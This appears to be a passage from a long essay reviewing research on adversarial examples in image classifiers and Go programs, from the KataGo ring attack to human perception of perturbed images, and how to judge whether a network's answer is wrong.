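A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that the ring attack works because KataGo may judge whether a group is safe with a shortcut that passes counts of the free points around the stones from one stone to the next. The commenter estimated that such a shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on KataGo to learn the correct rule. According to a comment on *Beyond the board*, rings are also rare in the games KataGo plays against itself. If this explanation is right, KataGo resembles the network with the wrong multipliers, since both follow a rule that almost always agrees with the correct one on the inputs they usually get.

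KataGo's developers began trying to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the repaired program at 4,096 search steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs, each time training a new adversary against the repaired program. The results below are for programs that ran 65,536 search steps per move.

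| Repair | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| Replacing the network with a different design, a vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used variants of the ring attack, which look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against. The transformer's losses are evidence against blaming the original network design, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is training a program only against itself. The repairs helped somewhat. Another adversary beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096.

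Top Go programs still seem to have this weakness. In an August 2026 livestream, the champion Ke Jie, who once lost to AlphaGo, said that people could now beat top programs by playing as if they had no idea what they were doing, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This is a player's remark, not a measured result, but a member of Wang's team had already won with the same handicap.

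### Curves that cross themselves

Unlike Go positions and lists of 500 numbers, the inputs in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) are pictures. Kindermans and Staats wanted a problem that people could see and a computer could label. Their program turns 1,200 random numbers into a curve, draws it as a small greyscale image and calculates whether the curve crosses itself. They trained a network on 66 million of these images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet contains, and it labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly.

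They also estimated how difficult each image was, using its distance from the true boundary. They measured this by changing the 1,200 numbers until the curve gained or lost a crossing. Of the images the network got wrong, 53% were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 6% of all images. Most of these ordinary errors were therefore on images close to the boundary, such as ones with a crossing that is hard to spot.

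By contrast, an attack on the pixels reduced the network's accuracy to 12.86% with a perturbation that people could hardly see. The errors were no closer to the true boundary than images in general, and many of the misclassified curves had an obvious crossing. The researchers then let the attacker change only the 1,200 numbers, so that every altered image was still a proper drawing of a curve, and they recalculated the label each time. The strongest such attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Limiting the search to realistic images therefore removed over 90% of the errors, and those that remained tended to be on difficult images.

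The program calculates the label from the curve, but the pixel attack produces an image that is no longer an exact drawing of any curve. Kindermans and Staats note that the true boundary isn't defined in the space of pixels. The network's blatant errors are therefore judged by the label inherited from the original image, not by a calculated answer. That label is very plausible when the crossing is in plain view, but it rests on the same assumption as the label of the altered panda. The errors that the definition does cover are few and mostly excusable.

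The researchers could extend the definition to noisy drawings by deciding how to label them. They kept each curve's original label and trained another network on images with random noise added. The noise was about 32 times as large in total as the attacker's perturbation, so the attacked images now fell well within the range of the training images. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This suggests that the first network did badly on the attacked images mainly because its training had not covered how to label such images.

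The remedy is less effective on larger images. With four times as many pixels and the same amount of change per pixel, accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. The researchers don't expect the method to scale indefinitely.

### Faces with a known best answer

Richardson and Weiss avoided the gap in the definition by building a population in which every possible image has a most probable label, including images that an attacker has altered. They fitted one statistical model to photographs of faces with a feature, such as a smile, and another to photographs without it, then drew new, slightly blurred faces from both models. Each model assigns a probability to every image, so the best possible classifier picks the model that gives the image the higher probability. They made twelve datasets of faces and three of handwritten digits, and the best classifier was almost always right on all of them.

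They measured robustness by the average size of the perturbation needed to change a classifier's answer, taking the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For these faces, a perturbation below about 1.5 was almost invisible, while one of about 3 visibly changed the face. The results for "smiling" were:

| Classifier | Average perturbation needed |
|---|---|
| Best possible classifier | 3.14 |
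| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network, the usual type for images | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine with a flat boundary | 0.58 |

If the best classifier usually changes its answer only after a perturbation of about 3, most faces altered by 0.86 still have their original most probable label. The network's new answer is therefore usually a worse guess than its old one, whatever people say about the face. The network was vulnerable in this way on all 15 datasets. Making it wider or deeper didn't help, nor did training it on up to a million images. Training it on perturbed images made it robust in only one setting, where it also became considerably less accurate.

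This supports the view that the network is wrong, but the same study describes populations where the network could be right and the viewer wrong. Suppose that on some measurement male faces are very close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, while female faces vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A face that measures zero is 100 times as likely to be male. But male faces almost never reach 0.03, and from about that point "female" is the more probable label, so a change too small to see can change the best answer. When Richardson and Weiss added a broadly spread group of images to each class, the perturbation needed to change the best classifier's answer about male and female faces fell from 3.3 to 0.9. A viewer who saw no difference and kept the old label would be choosing the less probable one, at least if the altered image had come from that population without an attacker's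 help.

### From invented problems to photographs

The obvious objection to most of these tests is that the researchers invented the problems. Natural images aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Gilmer and colleagues found evidence for this objection in MNIST's handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. Errors this rare could therefore be much farther from the digits, so geometry alone doesn't explain why they are so close.

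The objection is a strong one against using the spheres to explain why networks misclassify photographs. But the network's answers about the spheres are still mathematically wrong. The objection also doesn't excuse KataGo's errors, since nobody invented Go to make networks fail. Therefore, not every adversarial error is merely a disagreement over standards.

It is harder to say how many errors about photographs are of this kind. Richardson and Weiss repeated their comparison on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the networks again changed their answers after much smaller perturbations than the support vector machines with curved boundaries. But on the CIFAR-10 pairs those support vector machines were on average 7% less accurate than the networks, so they may have gained stability by losing accuracy. More importantly, nobody knows the best possible classifier for real photographs.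 The researchers counted an attack as successful when the classifier changed its prediction, so their results show how easily predictions change without showing which changes were errors.

We can call the changed prediction wrong only if we assume that the altered photograph keeps its original label. The experiments with artificial faces make it likely that the label still applies when a perturbation is as faint as the panda's, and that the network has guessed wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the assumption is less secure at 8/255.

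## Category boundaries and how a mismatch is measured

We need a standard of correctness to say that a classifier mislabels an altered photograph, but not to say that it divides images differently from people. Two classifiers have different boundaries if they label at least one input differently. Almost any two classifiers differ in this sense, and so do any two people, so a useful comparison has to measure where they differ and by how much.

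Where a network disagrees with people matters because people's categories have unclear cases. Charles Sanders Peirce, in a 1902 dictionary entry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, described cases where it is uncertain whether a word applies "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because anyone lacks information. An image is a clear cat if nearly all viewers confidently label it "cat" under stated conditions, and an unclear case if viewers hesitate or split. If a network outputs "dog" for an unclear case, it still agrees with some viewers. Only when it outputs "dog" for a clear cat, and so disagrees with nearly everyone, is the disagreement good evidence that its boundary is in a different place from ours.

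### Turning a cat into a dog

Take a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, and fade one into the other in 255 steps. After step k, each number in the image is

cat value + (k/255) × (dog value − cat value)

Two pixel values can differ by at most 255, so no value changes by more than one brightness level in a single step. People can't see a change that small. (If somebody with an excellent screen could, we could change fewer pixels at a time and take more steps.)

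Suppose a classifier labels the first image in the series "cat" and the last one "dog". If it gave every image the same label as the one before, the last image would also be labelled "cat". So somewhere in the series it must give different labels to two neighbours that look identical. This holds however the classifier works, even if it outputs "fox" for some images in the middle. It applies to the most robust network, to a classifier that always gives the most probable label, and to a person who has to answer "cat" or "dog" every time.

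This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something into a heap, so a million grains are apparently not a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) calls the feature of vague words that causes the paradox "tolerance". If a vague word applies to one thing in such a series, it seems to apply to the next. For pictures, tolerance would mean that anything that looks the same as a picture of a cat is also a picture of a cat. This is hard to deny for any one pair of neighbours, but applying it 255 times leads to the conclusion that the picture of a dog is a picture of a cat.

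The paradox also limits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about the panda, that a classifier shouldn't respond differently to two inputs whose differences are all smaller than the precision of the recording. No classifier with at least two labels can follow that rule everywhere, because we can make the steps in the series as fine as we like. A classifier could follow a weaker rule, such as giving the same label to all inputs that round to the same 8-bit image, and that is enough to criticise the network's two answers about the panda.

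Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong in the paradox. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On this view, there is a last cat in the series, and a classifier that switches one image too early makes a mistake that nobody could detect. Most other theories hold that there is no fact about which image is the last cat, so the classifier can switch anywhere in the unclear region without being wrong. On all these theories, nobody can fault a classifier just for switching between two look-alikes in the middle of the series.

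People who have to give an answer do draw a line, but its position varies. Égré, in *Soritical Series and Fisher Series*, describes an experiment in which people judged a series of shades between blue and green. The shade at which they switched answers depended on which way the series ran, because they tended to keep their previous answer. Égré also discusses 15 drawings, made in the 1960s by the psychologist G. Fisher, in which a man's face gradually becomes a girl holding a mirror. Fisher showed the drawings in random order to 200 people and asked what they saw first. The seventh drawing came closest to an even split, but some people gave the unusual answer even at the ends of the series, with 29 seeing the girl in the first drawing and 7 seeing the man in the last. The human boundary is more like a region than a line, and answers within it depend on the viewer and on what the viewer has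 just seen.

Suppose viewers confidently say "cat" up to the 100th image of our series and "dog" from the 160th on. A network that switches from "cat" to "dog" at the 130th image divides the series about as well as any person does. One that switches at the 3rd has a boundary mismatch, because people clearly see a cat on both sides of the switch. The panda is a mismatch for the same reason. But the series could easily miss such a case, because it only includes images on the straight line between two photographs, while an attacker searches in every direction for the nearest switch.

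Like Suggala and colleagues, Wang, Gao and Qi count x′ as an adversarial example only if people give it the same label as x (*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, 2017). But they measure how close x and x′ are by the features people use to classify them, not by pixel values. They simplify the definition by assuming that people always give the same label to inputs that are close by this measure. The assumption is reasonable around a clear cat, but it can't be true along the whole series, because people eventually change their label to "dog".

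### Inputs that people cannot tell apart

Kamberov generalizes the argument in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*. Two inputs are "Doppelgängers" if a person can't tell them apart at the time. A chain of inputs, each a Doppelgänger of the next, can connect two inputs that look completely different. If such chains connect every input to every other, any classifier that uses at least two labels must give different labels to some pair of Doppelgängers, however it is trained.

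Kamberov's simplest example is a stimulus that varies only in strength, such as a light. By Weber's law, people notice a difference only when the ratio of two strengths exceeds a certain value. If that value is 1.02, people can't tell a brightness of 100 from 101, or 101 from 102, and small steps like these connect the dimmest light to the brightest. Any division into "dim" and "bright" therefore puts two lights that look the same in different categories.

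If the inputs instead form separate islands, with no chain between them, a classifier can give each island a single label and so never give Doppelgängers different labels. This requires at least as many islands as labels. Kamberov calls a classification problem "well defined" if such a classifier exists, and holds that some problems aren't well defined because the classes themselves are ambiguous.

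By this test, sorting all possible images into cats and dogs isn't well defined, since any image can be gradually faded into any other. Limiting the inputs to real photographs doesn't obviously help. We could photograph a cat as the light fails until the picture is black, replace the cat with a dog in the dark, and keep taking photographs as the light returns. Every picture would be an unaltered photograph, and each would look the same as the one after it.

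The result shows that some look-alikes must have different labels, but not that any of them must be close to a clear image of a panda. A classifier could confine them all to unclear cases, such as double exposures and dark rooms, so the result doesn't justify dismissing adversarial examples as harmless consequences of vague categories.

Kamberov also proposes a measure of how mixed a classifier's labels are around an image x. If p_j is the share of x's look-alikes that get label j, the measure is

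H(x) = −Σ p_j log p_j

which is zero when all the look-alikes get the same label and highest when the labels are evenly mixed. This doesn't distinguish a mismatch from a harmless switch. In the middle of the fading series, H can be high without any mismatch. At a plain panda it may be almost zero, because random changes rarely alter a network's label, even though an attacker can find one that does. To find mismatches, we have to choose images carefully and ask people about them.

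### Images that make classifiers disagree

A network can agree with people about nearly all ordinary photographs and still use a different boundary. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This works on most photographs because owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network's answers would stop matching people's if it were shown a lion photographed with a phone. A formula gives the true boundary for the two spheres, but nobody has a formula for the human boundary, so the researchers needed a way to find images that would reveal a mismatch.

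Their method is to look for images on which two classifiers disagree. A person can't agree with both, so every answer counts against at least one of them. To get an image that classifier A labels 7 and classifier B labels 3, a program starts from random noise and follows the gradient to raise the smallest of four numbers:

- A's score for 7
- 1 minus A's score for 3
- B's score for 3
- 1 minus B's score for 7

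The image is "controversial" if all four values are at least 0.75. Computing them doesn't require the correct label or the assumption that an altered image keeps the label of the original. Golan and colleagues add that at least one of the classifiers must be wrong, however we define correctness. This holds if the image has a correct label, which is doubtful for images made from noise.

In the first experiment, 30 people viewed 720 controversial images made with nine digit classifiers, along with 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present, and they could rate all ten at zero. The researchers then measured how well each classifier's scores correlated with each person's ratings.

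People's ratings differ, so no classifier could predict everyone's perfectly. The researchers estimated a noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach. They got a lower estimate by predicting each person's ratings from the average of everyone else's. The upper estimate is the highest average correlation with all the participants' ratings that any single set of predictions could achieve. A model that scores below the lower estimate fails to capture something the participants' ratings have in common.

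All nine digit classifiers were below it, and so were all seven classifiers in a second experiment with CIFAR-10 images and 60 people. When the program made images that two ordinary networks would classify differently, the images usually meant nothing to people. One network still classified such images as digits, although it had been trained on many images without digits. The models that best predicted people's ratings had learned what images are like, in addition to or instead of learning to tell the classes apart. But these models were worse than some ordinary networks at predicting people's answers about ordinary images, so no model matched people on both kinds of image.

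### The experiment on hardened classifiers

Reznik and colleagues repeated the experiment with an image generator to avoid images that look like nothing. The generator turns 128 random numbers and a requested class into a picture. For each image, they chose two hardened ImageNet classifiers and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car". An evolutionary search then adjusted the random numbers and the requested mix of the two classes until one classifier gave a high score to "lion" and the other to "race car".

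Four classifiers make six pairs, and eight classes make 56 ordered pairs. With three images for each combination, there were 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Each of 60 participants saw 168 of them, chose between the two labels without a time limit, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

| Predictor of a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
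| Each of the four classifiers, on images made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images made to target the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other hardened classifiers, on all the images | 67.3% on average |
| Another participant | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other nine participants | 85.0–86.8% |

The last row is the lower estimate of the noise ceiling for the images that targeted each classifier. A coin toss would score 50%.

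The classifiers also disagreed with people on clear cases. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the four targeted classifiers agreed with them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. On choices that participants called certain, the classifiers agreed between 48.0% and 52.6% of the time, while other participants' majority answers predicted these choices about 93% of the time. A more sensitive measure included how strongly each classifier preferred one label and how confident each person was. On this scale, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, two of the classifiers did better than chance but scored only 0.10 and 0.15.

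### Whether the selection of images explains the result

The researchers kept only images on which classifiers disagree, which partly guaranteed a poor result for the targeted classifiers. Every participant had to choose one of two labels, and each of the two targeted classifiers ranked a different one higher. Exactly one classifier therefore matched each choice, so the scores for any pair had to add up to 100%. Each classifier was paired with each of the others on the same number of images, so the average for all four had to be 50%, as it was, however good the classifiers were.

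Reznik and colleagues reply that an individual classifier could still have scored well. They simulated participants whose preferences came from one of the four classifiers, with enough random variation to match the disagreement among real people. The simulated participants agreed with their source classifier between 85.5% and 87.9% of the time, depending on the classifier. None of the four classifiers stood out in this way with real participants.

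The simulation shows that a classifier could have done well, but the average across the four was still fixed in advance at 50%. If one had scored 86%, the other three would have had to average 38%. The near-chance scores show that none of the four matches people closely, and that each confidently gives the unpopular answer for a large number of images. They don't show how common such images are, or that classifiers in general match people only half the time.

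The 17 other classifiers give a better estimate of the gap, because the researchers didn't use them to make or choose the images, and nothing forced their average agreement to be 50%. They agreed with an individual participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did. Both rates were well above the 50% expected by chance, but the classifiers' margin above 50% was only a little over half of the participants' margin. These images are still unusual, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary photographs.

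People also had an advantage over the four targeted classifiers, since nobody searched for images on which two particular people disagree. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion that each person's visual system has its own weaknesses, which are hard to find because we can't run a search against one person's brain. This advantage may explain some of the difference between the table's first two rows, but not the gap for the 17 classifiers, which weren't targeted either.

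These results don't establish whether the people or the classifiers were wrong. The images were generated, so there was no real lion or race car to check the labels against, and the request to the generator doesn't determine the correct label either, because it was for a mixture of both classes. If human consensus determines the correct label, the classifiers were wrong about many images on which people were unanimous.

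### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Doppelgängers are different inputs that people can't tell apart. A mismatch can also run the other way, when a network can't tell apart inputs that look completely different to us. The altered digits that viewers read as a 3 while a classifier still output 8 are an example. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) developed a general test for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

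In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. A screen, for example, can match a pure yellow light by mixing red and green. To make a "model metamer", the researchers showed a network a photograph and recorded the numbers it computed at one stage. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network computed nearly the same numbers at that stage. All later stages depend only on those numbers, so the network gives the new image the same label as the photograph. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should recognise the same object in both.

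People could usually recognise metamers from early stages, but their recognition declined from stage to stage in all ten standard vision networks tested. At the last stages, people who had to pick one of 16 categories did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. The same happened with two networks that recognise spoken words. It also happened with networks that learned without labels and with networks trained to rely more on shape than on texture, so neither human labels nor a preference for texture seems to be the cause.

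Like people, other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers, and how well they did was a good predictor of how well people did. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, and that the task doesn't require ignoring it. Reznik and colleagues' results fit this, since a classifier agreed with people much more often on images made to target other classifiers than on images made to target it.

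### How many dimensions a category has

Controversial images and metamers show that mismatches exist, but not how much of the space of images they cover. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing the images a network confidently assigns to a class with photographs of that class. They counted the dimensions of each collection in two ways.

The first, the participation ratio, asks how many directions contribute substantially to the variation among the images. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances in independent directions, the ratio is

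(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, it equals k. If the variances in three directions are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, which is less than 3 because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

The other measure divides each image's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In a collection with d dimensions, the share of images for which this ratio exceeds μ is about μ⁻ᵈ, so researchers can estimate d from the observed ratios. On a line, half the ratios are above 2, compared with only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The number of images needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, and with fewer images the estimate is too low.

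The figures given earlier, about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for photographs, are participation ratios. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues think this explains adversarial examples. The expected squared distance between two random CIFAR-sized images, with values from 0 to 1, is 3,072/6 = 512. If a category is a simple rounded shape with d dimensions, the squared distance from a random image to it contains the term (3,072 − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. For a shape about as large as their estimate of the network's category, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is 3,072. A category that extends in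 nearly every direction is therefore close to all images, including photographs of dogs.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The human side of the comparison includes only photographs, which greatly affects any strict count of dimensions. If any of the 3,072 numbers in a clear photograph of a cat is changed slightly, people still see a cat, so the full set of images that people call cats also extends in all 3,072 directions. If dimension means the number of independent ways to move without leaving the category, the human category has as many dimensions as the network's. The two categories must differ in how far one can move before leaving them.

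The participation ratio is less sensitive to this problem, because small variations hardly affect it. Suppose we add random noise to the photographs, with the same variance in every direction and a total variance s times that of the photographs themselves. A participation ratio of 10 then becomes

(1 + s)² / (1/10 + (2s + s²)/3,072)

Adding noise with 1% of the photographs' variance raises the human figure only to 10.2. Noise as strong as the photographs, which would make many of these tiny images hard to recognise, raises it to about 40. Drawings, cartoons and strange colours would raise it further by an unknown amount, but noise alone leaves it far below 3,060.

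The way the researchers collected the network's images is a more serious problem. The random noise at the start of each search varies equally in all directions, and an ordinary network needs only a small change to reach 90% confidence, so the final images are still mostly noise. A fair test of people would also start from noise and stop when viewers confidently said "cat". The resulting images would probably contain a visible cat and a lot of leftover noise, and would have a higher participation ratio than photographs.

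Their results with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, also support this reading. The images CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio of over 135,000, and so did those it matched to a string of random letters. The measure therefore seems to show how easily noise can get a high score, whatever the concept. CLIP still differs strikingly from people, who don't see bedrooms in noise.

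### Whether hardening brings the boundaries together

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. More robust networks had categories of lower dimension, although nobody had trained the networks to lower it. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. For a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, such as "horse", "dog" and "deer", searches that started from noise ended in recognisable animals.

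This is good evidence that hardening changes the boundary in the right direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Hardened networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they label correctly, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks. A threshold of 90% therefore selects only unusually strong examples from a hardened network, which alone could lower the measured dimension.

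Hardening also helped in other experiments. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Golan and colleagues, the two hardened networks predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary ones did. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised the metamers of hardened networks more often, and that training on random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. Images designed with hardened networks can also change what people report seeing.

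But more robust networks don't reliably agree more with people. Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and the recognisability of metamers across all the vision networks they first compared, but this came mostly from the difference between hardened networks and the rest. Among 25 hardened networks, the correlation was 0.31 and could have been due to chance. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robustness and human agreement among their 17 classifiers. A small sample of fairly similar networks could hide a modest relation, but neither result suggests that the most robust classifier on a benchmark will also agree most with people.

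Reznik and colleagues point out that hardening trains a network to keep the same label within a small distance of each training photograph, but gives no direct guidance about where the boundary should go beyond that distance. Two networks can therefore satisfy the same benchmark and put the boundary between lions and race cars in very different places. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to learn what the images in each class look like, as the best models in Golan and colleagues' experiments did, but it is not yet known whether this brings the boundaries closer on ImageNet.

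## Whether people can see what the machine sees

Since 2018, several groups of researchers have shown people altered images and found that adversarial perturbations influence people as well as networks, contrary to what most discussions of adversarial examples assume. The effect ranges from barely measurable to overwhelming, depending on how long people look, which answers they may give and which network the researchers used to design the perturbation.

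### A glimpse of an altered photograph

Elsayed and colleagues made the task hard enough to reveal even a weak influence. Thirty-eight people saw photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by ten flashes of black-and-white noise. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

Nobody can compute a gradient for a brain, so the researchers hoped perturbations that fool many networks would also fool people. They computed each perturbation on ten networks at once and used it only if it fooled all ten. They also blurred the networks' input away from the centre, as the eye does, so that the perturbation couldn't depend on details people can't resolve. Each pixel could change by at most 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is four times the usual limit of 8 and enough to notice on the screen.

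Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so as a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down in some trials before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount and kind of noise the same, but the pattern no longer lined up with the picture. Two other networks almost never assigned the attacker's label to pictures with flipped perturbations, but did so between 57% and 89% of the time when the perturbations were upright.

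People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher. Each person worked with up to three pairs of classes, and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and pair.

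An upright perturbation might still do more damage than a flipped one by covering the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which neither answer was right. For example, they altered a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked people to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only hid details, people would choose "dog" half the time. People chose the class the image had been altered towards more often than that for all three pairs of classes, and most often for spiders and snakes. The bias was clear when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

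This is good evidence that the perturbations contained something people associate with the attacker's class. The perturbations may also have caused some of the extra errors by covering details in the images. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, people still made mistakes on 13.5% of the images with upright perturbations and 8.9% of the controls.

Elsayed and colleagues asked whether they had fooled people or had turned the images into pictures of something else. They concluded that they had fooled people, because a viewer with unlimited time would generally still give the original label. They were therefore judging what people see in a brief look by what people see in a careful one. As they point out, anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time can't use that standard and would need a better source of correct labels than human viewers.

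### Guessing what a machine would say

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out which labels networks had given to adversarial images. They collected five sets of images that other researchers had made to fool networks, without considering human vision. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people. They told most participants that a machine had labelled the images, sometimes with surprising answers, and asked them to guess which label it gave.

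The first experiments used 48 of the abstract patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, such as a golden blob that a network labelled "bagel". Given the network's label and a random one from the same set, people chose the network's label 74% of the time. When the alternative was the network's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob, they still preferred the top-ranked one on average.

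One version asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine, and offered all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone report that 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance, and that agreement was above chance for 81% of the images. They concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to what a network will answer.

The figure of 90% is easy to misread. It's the share of people who did better than chance, and chance was one match in 48. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that two matches were enough to count, and that half of the people with exactly one match counted too. By this measure, even blindfolded people would score well. A person who guesses has a 26.4% chance of at least two matches and a 37.2% chance of exactly one, so the expected score is

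26.4% + 37.2%/2 = 45%.

Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of images on which a person chose the network's label. The table shows these averages next to the original figures.

| Images and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
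| Abstract patterns, 48 labels, "guess the machine's answer" | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels without the original one | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer models of objects with an altered surface | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

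People who were asked "What is this?" therefore agreed with the network about one time in ten, almost five times as often as guessing would predict. Their choices were related to the network's, which is what Zhou and Firestone set out to test, but the relation was weak. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half of the images.

The agreement also came mainly from a minority of the patterns. One that a network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. Others shared a few features with the named object, such as the repeated rectangles of a computer keyboard. On 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was no better than chance.

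### How the choice of labels and images affects agreement

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour and rough shape. People could easily pick the network's label "volcano" for a glowing orange curve, for example, if the other choices were "bagel" and "pinwheel". They tested ten of the patterns with four labels each. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. With alternatives that shared the pattern's obvious features, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

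The choice of image mattered just as much. For each of ten classes, a separate group of people saw five patterns that a network confidently assigned to that class and picked the most and least convincing. Participants then agreed with the network well above chance on the most convincing patterns and below chance on the least convincing. Agreement was at chance for every static-like image that the researchers made themselves.

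These scores are low partly because the researchers chose tempting alternatives in one experiment and the least convincing images in another, so they don't measure how well people would do on a typical adversarial image, if there is one. But the network chose among 1,000 labels, including the tempting ones, and still gave "volcano" a score of over 99%. The orange curve only helped people narrow the options to things with a glowing orange curve.

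An image that fools only one network might exploit a quirk that other networks don't share, so Dujmović and colleagues also used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike with high confidence. When the alternatives were tempting, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. They agreed with one another more than with the networks, which suggests that they saw something in common in these images, but not what the networks responded to.

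### Looking like something and looking to be it

Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised a bagel the way they would recognise one on a plate. They distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but nobody believes there's a dog in the sky. A snakeskin shoe looks like a snake in some respects, and a rubber duck looks like a duck, but neither looks to be the animal.

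People will say "dog" if asked which animal the cloud looks most like, but they will call it a cloud if asked what it is. If an experimenter removes "cloud" from the list of answers and makes them choose, they will say "dog" again, and a scorer who treats that as a statement about what is in the sky will record that they mistook a cloud for a dog.

A standard classifier is always in this position, because it has no output for "looks like a bagel but is really a pattern". "Bagel" may be a reasonable answer to what the pattern looks most like, but we call it an error because we read it as an answer to what the pattern shows. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks might agree with us about the pattern if they could express the difference between what it looks like and what it is.

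The network's high confidence seems to count against this suggestion, since a person who finds a cloud slightly dog-like wouldn't be 99% sure of anything. But the confidence score is also a comparison between labels. The last step of a standard classifier turns a raw score z for each class into

p(c | x) = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the result unchanged. Suppose that "bagel" has a raw score of 20 and the other 999 labels have 8 each. The network then gives "bagel" a confidence of 99.4%. If the raw scores are −2 and −14 instead, the confidence is exactly the same. It measures how far "bagel" is ahead of the other labels, and it can be high for an image that looks very little like a bagel as long as it looks even less like everything else.

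This is a good defence of some labels for images that depict nothing. An experiment that forces people to choose a label may show that they and the network respond to the same resemblances. If so, it would be unfair to blame the network for failing to indicate that no bagel was there. The fault would lie at least partly with the engineers who gave it no way to do so, or with users who take the label as a report of what is in front of the camera.

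This can't be the whole explanation, though. Golan and colleagues tested a network trained on many images without digits, and it still classified meaningless images as digits. Chat systems can put the distinction into words, but perturbations mislead them too. The defence also requires a resemblance that people can find, and Dujmović and colleagues produced many images in which people can't find one.

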